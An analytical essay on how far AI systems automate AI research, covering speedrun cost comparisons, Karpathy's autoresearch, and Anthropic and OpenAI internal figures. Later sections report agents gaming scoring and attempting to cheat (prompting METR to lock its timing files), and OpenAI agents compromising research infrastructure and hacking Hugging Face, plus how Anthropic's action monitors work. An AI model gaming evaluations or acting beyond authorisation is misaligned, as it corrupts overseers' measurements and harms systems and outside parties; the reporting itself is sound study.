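In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their best researchers. It paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest and that only a few senior people got offers on that scale.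 Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, but they agreed that Meta had made some offers that large.

They look less strange when compared with the compute budgets. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research and training compute at about $9 billion. Someone who made that compute 1.1% more productive for a year would have been worth about $100 million. If researchers and experiments are complements, larger compute budgets make good researchers more valuable, and the budgets have kept growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025, though much of that will serve customers.

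There is less evidence on whether companies still wanted more people in 2026, when agents were writing much of their code. The staff estimates that Cunningham and colleagues had collected by September 2026 stop at 2025 and don't separate researchers and engineers from other employees. Chinese companies were at least advertising jobs, and Wu, Denain and Ho gathered more than 1,600 postings from six of them, including DeepSeek and MiniMax. Postings show that a company wants to hire, but not whether it found anyone or how many people left.

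### What high pay proves

Meta would not have made such offers in 2025 if a model or ordinary engineers could have done the same work for less. The offers are therefore good evidence that AI research, or at least the work these people did, was not yet automatable in the sense Cunningham and colleagues use.

Researchers' high pay is much weaker evidence that AI progress would have stopped without them. Pay depends on what one more person adds and on how many others could do the same work. A researcher can be worth $100 million to Meta even if others in the field would have found her ideas a year later. Some of the money also bought an advantage over competitors. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta brings knowledge of methods that already work, and OpenAI loses her. Both effects can be very valuable to Meta without advancing AI as a whole.

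The high pay of a few star researchers also does not show that a laboratory needs its thousands of other employees. Tadepalli criticises the usual growth models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He is surely right that the students could not. But if a handful of people do the work that nobody else can, the median engineer is easier to replace than one would think from the headcounts, and so is anyone whose job is to carry out those few people's ideas.

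High pay also gives companies a reason to look for a replacement, just as the cost of programmers led Backus to propose Fortran.

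## The NanoGPT speedrun: what an improvement costs from people and from agents

AI companies rarely disclose what a single improvement cost them, so outsiders can't tell whether a model could have made it for less. The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest where squared ReLU appeared, offers a rare chance to find out. Volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, and anyone can read the code behind each record.

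In *modded-nanogpt*, Jordan sets the task of training a network to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Validation loss is the model's error on text not used in training, here from a collection of web pages called FineWeb. The target matches the loss of a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained. Contestants may change the architecture, the training settings and the low-level code, but not the hardware or the target. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 33-fold speed-up.

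### What the improvements consist of

In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records by originality (METR, 2026). The most important was the third, which introduced a new optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's error into changes to its parameters. With the usual optimizers, a few directions tend to dominate each change to a layer's parameters. Muon evens out the directions, so the model also learns from the weaker ones. Two Chinese labs later used Muon to train much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

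Record 12 made training about 30% faster by adopting FlexAttention, a new tool for writing efficient versions of attention. The tool is sophisticated, but the contestant mostly just had to switch to it. Record 43 changed one line of code, based on a published paper, and took about five hours, nearly all of it spent tuning. Record 58 was more original. The contestant tried some 30 ideas over about three days of a Christmas holiday. The one that worked was a new way for attention heads, which usually operate separately, to work in pairs, and it saved 3.1%.

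METR attributes a speed-up of 6.7 times to techniques imported from elsewhere, 3.0 times to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6 times to the contestants' own inventions. These factors multiply to roughly the whole gain, so the inventions account for about 14% of it on a logarithmic scale. Inventions became more common later, when there was less left to borrow.

### The price of a 1% gain

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records had taken. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together had made training 9.8% faster. The contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on them, or roughly 14 hours for each 1% improvement in speed.

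METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. It estimated an average of 10 hours per 1% improvement. For the six records covered in the interviews, the hours contributors reported totaled 1.58 times the model's estimate. Applying that correction gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a junior AI researcher's pay, a 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

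Most of the time went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent about 25 hours on record 34, about 20 of them exploring before he found anything promising. The finished code shows little of this work. Record 46 took its author about 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the patch was small, and Opus 4.6 estimated that the work had taken seven hours.

A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive cuts of 1%, since 0.99^350 is about 1/33. At 16 hours each, those cuts would have taken about 5,600 hours. METR's total is only about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, because the early gains were much cheaper. Up to about record 19, when contestants were mostly applying known techniques, each 1% cut cost around $200. These early records account for about 264 of the cuts and the later ones for about 84, so at METR's two rates the early gains cost about $53,000 and the later ones about $210,000.

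By this estimate, the entire speed-up took less than a year of one person's full-time work. Uncertainty in the correction factor alone gives a 95% interval of 1,100 to 2,700 hours for the total, and the estimate's omissions mostly make it too low. METR did not count the time of people who wrote the papers that contestants borrowed from, or of those who tried for a record and never got one. One contributor also estimated that he spent around 500 hours on general thinking and chatting about the contest, though METR reports only several days in its main text. Spread over his 18 records, 500 hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours from the interviews.

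A 1% improvement cost about the same when the record was three minutes as when it was a minute and a half. This steadiness is more surprising than the cost itself, because one would expect improvements to get harder to find. In Jones's formula, β measures how much harder they get, and a steady cost implies a β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

### Six models with $10,000 each

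METR then gave the task to agents running on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. The agents started from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds to train. In each run, the agent had 32 H100s available and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on inference and experiments. Training times vary even when the code is the same, so an agent that keeps its best score will keep some lucky results. METR therefore re-ran each promising version at least 40 times.

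The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the re-runs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the full $10,000 budget, each 1% cost roughly $10,000 with GPT-5.5 and $7,000 with Opus 4.8. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's, so an acceptable 1% would cost about $20,000 with GPT-5.5 and $11,000 with Opus 4.8. The equivalent figure for people was $2,500.

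The agents did better on small budgets. METR summarises this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same gain. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. Four of the six models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and the other two had none. This comparison is close to a direct test of automatability, which requires AI to match human researchers at equal cost. On this one problem, the best agent met that requirement only up to about $3,300.

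The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The table also shows how quickly the agents ran out of improvements. Opus 4.8 spent $2,500 per 1% up to its horizon of $3,300, for a gain of about 1.3%. Its final gain, in the bottom row, was about 1.44%. The last $6,700 of its $10,000 budget therefore added at most 0.12 percentage points, at more than $55,000 per 1%.

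Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran them wastefully. People were far more frugal. One contributor used about $3,000 of computing for 18 records, mostly on a single chip. METR left such costs out of the human price. But making the agents' experiments cheaper would hardly raise the horizon. A gain of 1.44% is worth $3,600 of human work, so Opus 4.8's horizon could not exceed $3,600 even if its computing were free.

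A second run might not double the gain either. METR compares the problem to picking apples. Someone who can reach only the low branches fills a basket quickly but can't reach the rest by working longer.

The agents found some good improvements. GPT-5.5 timed the steps in its training logs and then rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips, a change the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch. Opus 4.8 gave the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, which reduced the total needed by about 60. But most of the changes were small adjustments to settings and unlikely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings.

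Some changes exploited the scoring. Opus 4.8 stopped training when the loss had only just reached the target, and the maintainer rejected the change as too fragile. Agents had tried to cheat outright in earlier versions of the test, so METR moved the clock and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit.

### Whether record 78 was a fair place to start

By record 78, people had been removing inefficiencies for almost two years, and four earlier records had been credited jointly to a person and an AI system. One of those systems, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. If agents tend to find the same kinds of improvement, the earlier systems had already found some of those that METR's agents might have found.

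But people also faced heavily optimised code. The $2,500 price comes from the records after number 19, when the easy gains were gone. An earlier start would also have let the agents use improvements described in their training data. When METR tried starting from record 12, Opus 4.7 proposed to apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had made later. None of the models METR started from record 78 showed any knowledge of later records. The late start therefore seems fair for comparing prices, though it can't show how much agents would gain on code that few people had worked on.

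The human price is a bigger problem for the comparison, because it counts only people who succeeded, while the agents' price includes the full cost of every run. In May 2026, for example, three Yale students set a record by cutting 0.6 seconds from the time, after dozens of failed experiments, as djdumpling (2026) recounts in *modded nanoGPT WR*. At METR's rate, that gain of about 0.7% should take one person 12 hours, but the students probably spent more than that between them. If the true human price were $10,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8 would have been cheaper across its entire budget.

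Newer models may also do better. METR tested neither Claude Fable 5 nor Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The AI company Prime Intellect has run newer models on a separate track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds and limits changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps in May, against a human baseline of 2,990. That took two agents about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. People then improved their own record. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps but closed only 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two models that did best in METR's test, closed 39% and 8%.

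Wang (2026) reported on X in June that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the main-track record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. If so, the system improved the record by about 3%, twice as much as Opus 4.8 did.

### Copying old records in 2025

A year earlier, agents had struggled even to copy improvements that people had already made. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the early records into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code of one record and tried to match the speed of the next. The score was the share of the human speed-up that it recovered:

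(old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

If people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cut it to nine, the agent scored 50%. In some runs the agent also had hints, ranging from an outline of the new code to a short paper explaining the idea.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the gain on average. Even with all the hints, including a description of the answer, the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 46%. But extra documentation did not always help. On the FlexAttention record, o3-mini's score fell from 10% to 6% when the team supplied documentation for it.

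Errors also accumulated in one experiment where the agent had to build each improvement on its own earlier code instead of the human version. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. An agent that works alone for days also has to build on its own earlier changes.

By the summer of 2026, agents were finding small improvements that nobody had described to them, in code that was much harder to improve. The two tests are too different to yield a rate of progress, but agents clearly got better. Researchers can't simply repeat the 2025 test on current models, because some of these models can now name the old records from memory.

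### Karpathy's automated tuning

An agent can find more improvements in code that one expert has tuned by hand than in code that dozens of contestants have worked over. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had spent months tuning his own program for training GPT-2-sized models. In March 2026 he gave the job to an agent, using a system he called autoresearch. The agent changes the training code, trains a small model for about five minutes and checks the loss. It keeps the change if the loss falls and otherwise reverses it.

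According to VentureBeat, the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run. It found adjustments that Karpathy had missed. In one part of the model, he had forgotten to apply weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large. Some of his optimizer settings also needed adjusting. On the podcast No Priors, he said he had not expected the system to work, because he had two decades of experience and thought the program was fairly well tuned.

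Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that a longer run tested about 700 changes in two days and kept 20. Together, those 20 changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. About one change in 35 worked, which is close to the rate for speedrun record 58, where one idea in 30 worked, although that idea was far more original.

The 11% cut is many times what METR's agents gained, but it was probably much easier to get. It equals about 11 or 12 successive cuts of 1%, which would have cost about $29,000 at the speedrun's later price and $2,300 at its early price. Karpathy's program already included many improvements from the speedrun, so the right figure may be between the two.

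Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered older methods of automated tuning, including neural architecture search. He replied that those were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. The critics have a point about the results, since an older program could also have found better optimizer settings, but someone would have had to tell it which settings to vary, which Karpathy's agent did not need.

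Karpathy concluded that researchers should stop supervising experiments wherever they can measure results objectively. He thinks they trust their own intuition too much and slow the system down by stopping to look at each result. He would let people add ideas to a queue, but agents would test them on small models and promote the best to larger ones. He expects every leading laboratory to do this and calls it "just engineering". But his own tweaks only had to carry over from one small model to another, while a leading laboratory needs tweaks found on small models to work on models thousands of times larger.

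He himself cautioned that nobody can automate research this way without a means of evaluating the result. He said on the podcast that models are worse at anything "softer", such as inferring what a person intended or asking a question when one is needed. For example, he said a model can work on a programming task for hours, but when he asks for a joke it still tells the one about atoms making everything up. He blamed the models' training, which rewards answers that a program can check.

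Karpathy made these remarks as an independent researcher, and he said people inside the labs feel pressure about what they can say. He joined Anthropic two months later. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), his job includes helping to launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.

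## Anthropic and OpenAI: how much of their own research AI now does

Karpathy's new employer, Anthropic, publishes figures on how much of its work it now gives to AI, and so does OpenAI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Most of the figures also show how much work AI systems do, which is much easier to measure than how much they speed up the research.

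### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main shared codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The company counts a line as Claude's if its records show that Claude wrote it. It thinks 80% is an underestimate, because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

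Anthropic's leaders had publicly claimed that AI wrote 90% or more of the company's code, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenged the claim in October 2025. He thought it might be true of some teams but probably not of merged code across the whole company. He may well have been right at the time. By the following May, AI's share of merged code had almost reached the claimed figure. The bigger problem is that a high share of AI-written lines doesn't prove that people are no longer needed, since they still decided what every program should do after Fortran took over much of the coding.

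The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That number had hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. If the engineer merged one unit of code a day in 2024 and merges eight now, Claude's 80% share is 6.4 units. At most one of those units can have replaced code that people used to write, so at least 5.4 are additional output.

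Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably never have paid an engineer to spend four years on the fixes, so they were presumably worth less to the company than that much of an engineer's time.

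Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the figure does imply, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. Suppose that every project needs coding and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, in fixed proportions, and that engineers used to spend half their time on each. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. With fixed proportions, code output can grow eightfold only if coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of engineers' time.

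More likely, engineers use code more freely now that it takes less effort to write. A commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. The gain in research then depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research if coding was half the work, but only 1.7 times as much if it was a quarter. These figures assume that the average line of code is as useful as it was in 2024.

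### What employees think they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI at all, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The wording sensibly excluded the extra work that people take on only because Claude makes it easy. Anthropic considers the answers plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

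METR's best-known evidence on this is a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than Mythos Preview, so we can infer little from the slowdown about Anthropic in 2026. The misjudgement is more worrying, because the participants had just done the work with and without AI and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic's researchers had a harder question to answer, because many of them could only imagine what a month without AI would now be like.

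In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. Many programmers did not want to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. METR concluded that programmers were probably benefiting more from AI than a year earlier, but that it would have to redesign the experiment to find out how much.

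METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 Risk Report. It thought the results provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, Anthropic had framed them poorly, and calibrated answers are generally hard to get. The later poll of 130 people was a reasonable size, but a larger sample doesn't correct the result if most people err in the same direction.

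### Tests of speed and judgement

Anthropic runs one coding test on every model it releases. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

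Since each model starts from the same program, this is good evidence that the models improved greatly at this kind of work. As Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, it is poor evidence about the training of real models, because the result depends on how much waste the starting program contains. On the heavily optimised speedrun code, Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5%. Training code that a company has spent years tuning is more like the speedrun code. The human figure is also for one researcher working for an afternoon, and a person with a month might get much further.

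Claude has also improved at vaguer tasks. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff give to Claude Code, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges the results, and counts a task as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another and, in about two hours, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

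The engineer in that case had already decided that the crashes were worth investigating. To test something closer to research taste, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive direction before eventually getting back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

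The researchers were very unlikely to do well on this test, because Anthropic had selected moments when they went wrong. To check whether the judge was biased, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge then preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

One can combine the two results in a rough calculation. If researchers go wrong in a share f of their decisions, the judge would prefer the model in

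0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of all cases. This exceeds one half only if f is above about 68%. So unless Anthropic's researchers choose badly about two times in three, they would do worse by letting the model make every decision. The calculation is crude, since the 20% is an approximate figure for several models and many decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clear successes.

The model could still be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is about to make a mistake. But Anthropic found those moments by looking back at finished sessions, and a researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know when she is about to make a mistake. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that somebody had already chosen. Choosing a bad project can waste months, and nobody can score that choice from the record of a single session.

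### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure meant to cover all of its AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of several figures that would help the public to follow AI development inside the companies. The measure, called the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, give the definitions and the results for August:

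| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, and lighter kinds of help above it | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | 64% to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without anyone's involvement | None |

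In February, Claude had "led" less than 1% of the work. The word can mislead, because at AL4 a person still decides what the project is for, and Claude's role is closer to a capable contractor's.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the numbers. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned its automation level.

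Claude was therefore assessing its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work, and the lack of a standard method. The records Claude used may also be incomplete, because an agent logs everything it does but researchers who settle a question over lunch leave no record. This would make Claude's share look too large even if the model that assigns the levels is unbiased.

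The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also overstate how much Claude improved, because the index counts a task only once it reaches a threshold. If Claude could already do most of a large group of tasks in February but needed slightly too much direction for AL4, a modest improvement could have moved the whole group over the threshold at once. For the same reason, the index could stall for a while even as Claude kept improving.

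Nor can one read the speed of research from the index, since people may still do the tasks that hold up all the others.

### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

Anthropic's August Risk Report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model in September. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7.

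METR published an outside estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

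METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, which is less than double. The earlier pace already included some help from AI, so the gain over having no AI at all would be larger.

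The researchers must have sped up by more than overall progress did, because part of that progress comes from growing compute. Suppose growing compute supplied half of the earlier progress and kept adding the same amount each year. For overall progress to reach 1.9 times its earlier rate, everything else had to go 2.8 times as fast. This is lower than the fourfold gain researchers reported in March, but no longer far below it.

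It is far below what employees reported in October. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain does not fully carry over to the company. For example, a researcher who finishes an analysis in an hour instead of a day may then wait three days for chips.

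METR's own estimate is also uncertain. Allowing for problems that the statistical interval leaves out, METR puts the acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which is where AI has improved most, and the period it uses for comparison may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot examine most of the reasoning because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information on a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

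Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but also a convenient one for a company about to go public.

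Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. Investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating, but its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks, from her reading of the policy, that the company has already crossed it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the August Risk Report understated the acceleration. So readers can't correct Anthropic's figures simply by lowering them all. Sceptics have also been wrong. Greenblatt, who doubted the 90% claim, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

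Anthropic's staff told METR that most progress came from people working with AI, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, Anthropic's engineers do a smaller share of the work than they did a year ago but are still needed for the most important part.

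### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to judge which ideas and results to pursue. People at the company still do that, and they also set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

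OpenAI reports that in mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, consumed more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers. One in ten used more than $7,000, which is almost six times what a junior researcher costs for an eight-hour day at METR's rate ($1,200). The comparison is rough, because OpenAI pays less than its customers do for the same computing and counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers.

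By the same month, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human total. OpenAI calculates agent workdays by dividing the agents' hours by eight, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the number measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

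OpenAI also used an AI classifier to sort agents' tasks by how long a person would need to do them and to judge, where the evidence allowed, whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents had succeeded at 60% of all tasks of that length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

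An intervention can be very small, however. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a task that would have taken her six hours, her help was necessary but took less than 3% of the time she would have spent doing the task herself. OpenAI counted the interventions but did not report how long they took. Their durations would have been more useful for judging how many such tasks one person can manage.

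OpenAI classified the tasks its researchers give agents by phase of research, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and stating a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. Agents might therefore do somewhat more planning than its share of tokens suggests, but the researchers who use them say they still set the direction themselves.

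One clear sign that agents have replaced human labour at OpenAI is that researchers now ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that its members could work on other improvements. Posts in a main support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. The staff who gave this help were good at it but still replaceable, and they found other work to do.

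The number of experiments per researcher also rose, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its available compute grew a great deal over the same period. Because agents and chips increased together, the rise cannot be attributed to one or the other. The historical data from the four laboratories had the same weakness.

### Human review and the pauses of 2026

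When agents write most of the code, people spend more of their time checking it. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. Five people working eight hours each can write and review eight changes a day. If agents do all the writing, the same five people can review 40. If the agents produce more than that, the rest have to wait, and faster agents only lengthen the queue. Anthropic reports that this has happened to its own code review, which is consistent with Amdahl's law. Similarly, its employees now produce far more proposals and prototypes than the company can pursue.

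A company can shorten the queue by automating the review too. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. That is impressive, because some very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds. Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, each of which somebody has to deal with.

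People may also become worse at reviewing. When Anthropic studied its own engineers, some worried about losing technical skill and becoming less able to supervise Claude's work. Reviewers have traditionally learnt to judge code by writing a lot of it. If new engineers never do that, in ten years the company could still need human reviewers but no longer have good ones, unless automated reviewers have improved enough to take over.

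Anthropic already relies on machines for nearly all of the routine monitoring of its agents. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track whether their ability to oversee AI research keeps up as the research accelerates. The answer isn't obvious when people review so few of the flagged transcripts.

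OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 arose from a need for people to supervise research rather than produce it. Supervisors matter because the research might carry on without them, whereas it would stop without indispensable producers. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The same agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI also restricted work on its Astra model because of signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.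 OpenAI paused work because its agents had done things that nobody had authorised, not because they were too weak to do the work, and it needed people to decide when the safeguards were good enough to continue. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

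## Agents set to open research questions

People at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose what their agents work on and which results to believe. In 2026, several groups tested how well agents could make these choices themselves by giving them whole research projects without intervening. The agents did very well when a program could score their results, and much worse when an expert had to judge them.

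### A weak teacher and a strong student

One of these projects came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If models become smarter than people, people will have to supervise work they don't fully understand. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. The labels are often wrong, and the stronger model has to learn despite the errors.

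Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to agents in April 2026. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student gets after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

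The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum. They recovered 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 in model use and computing.

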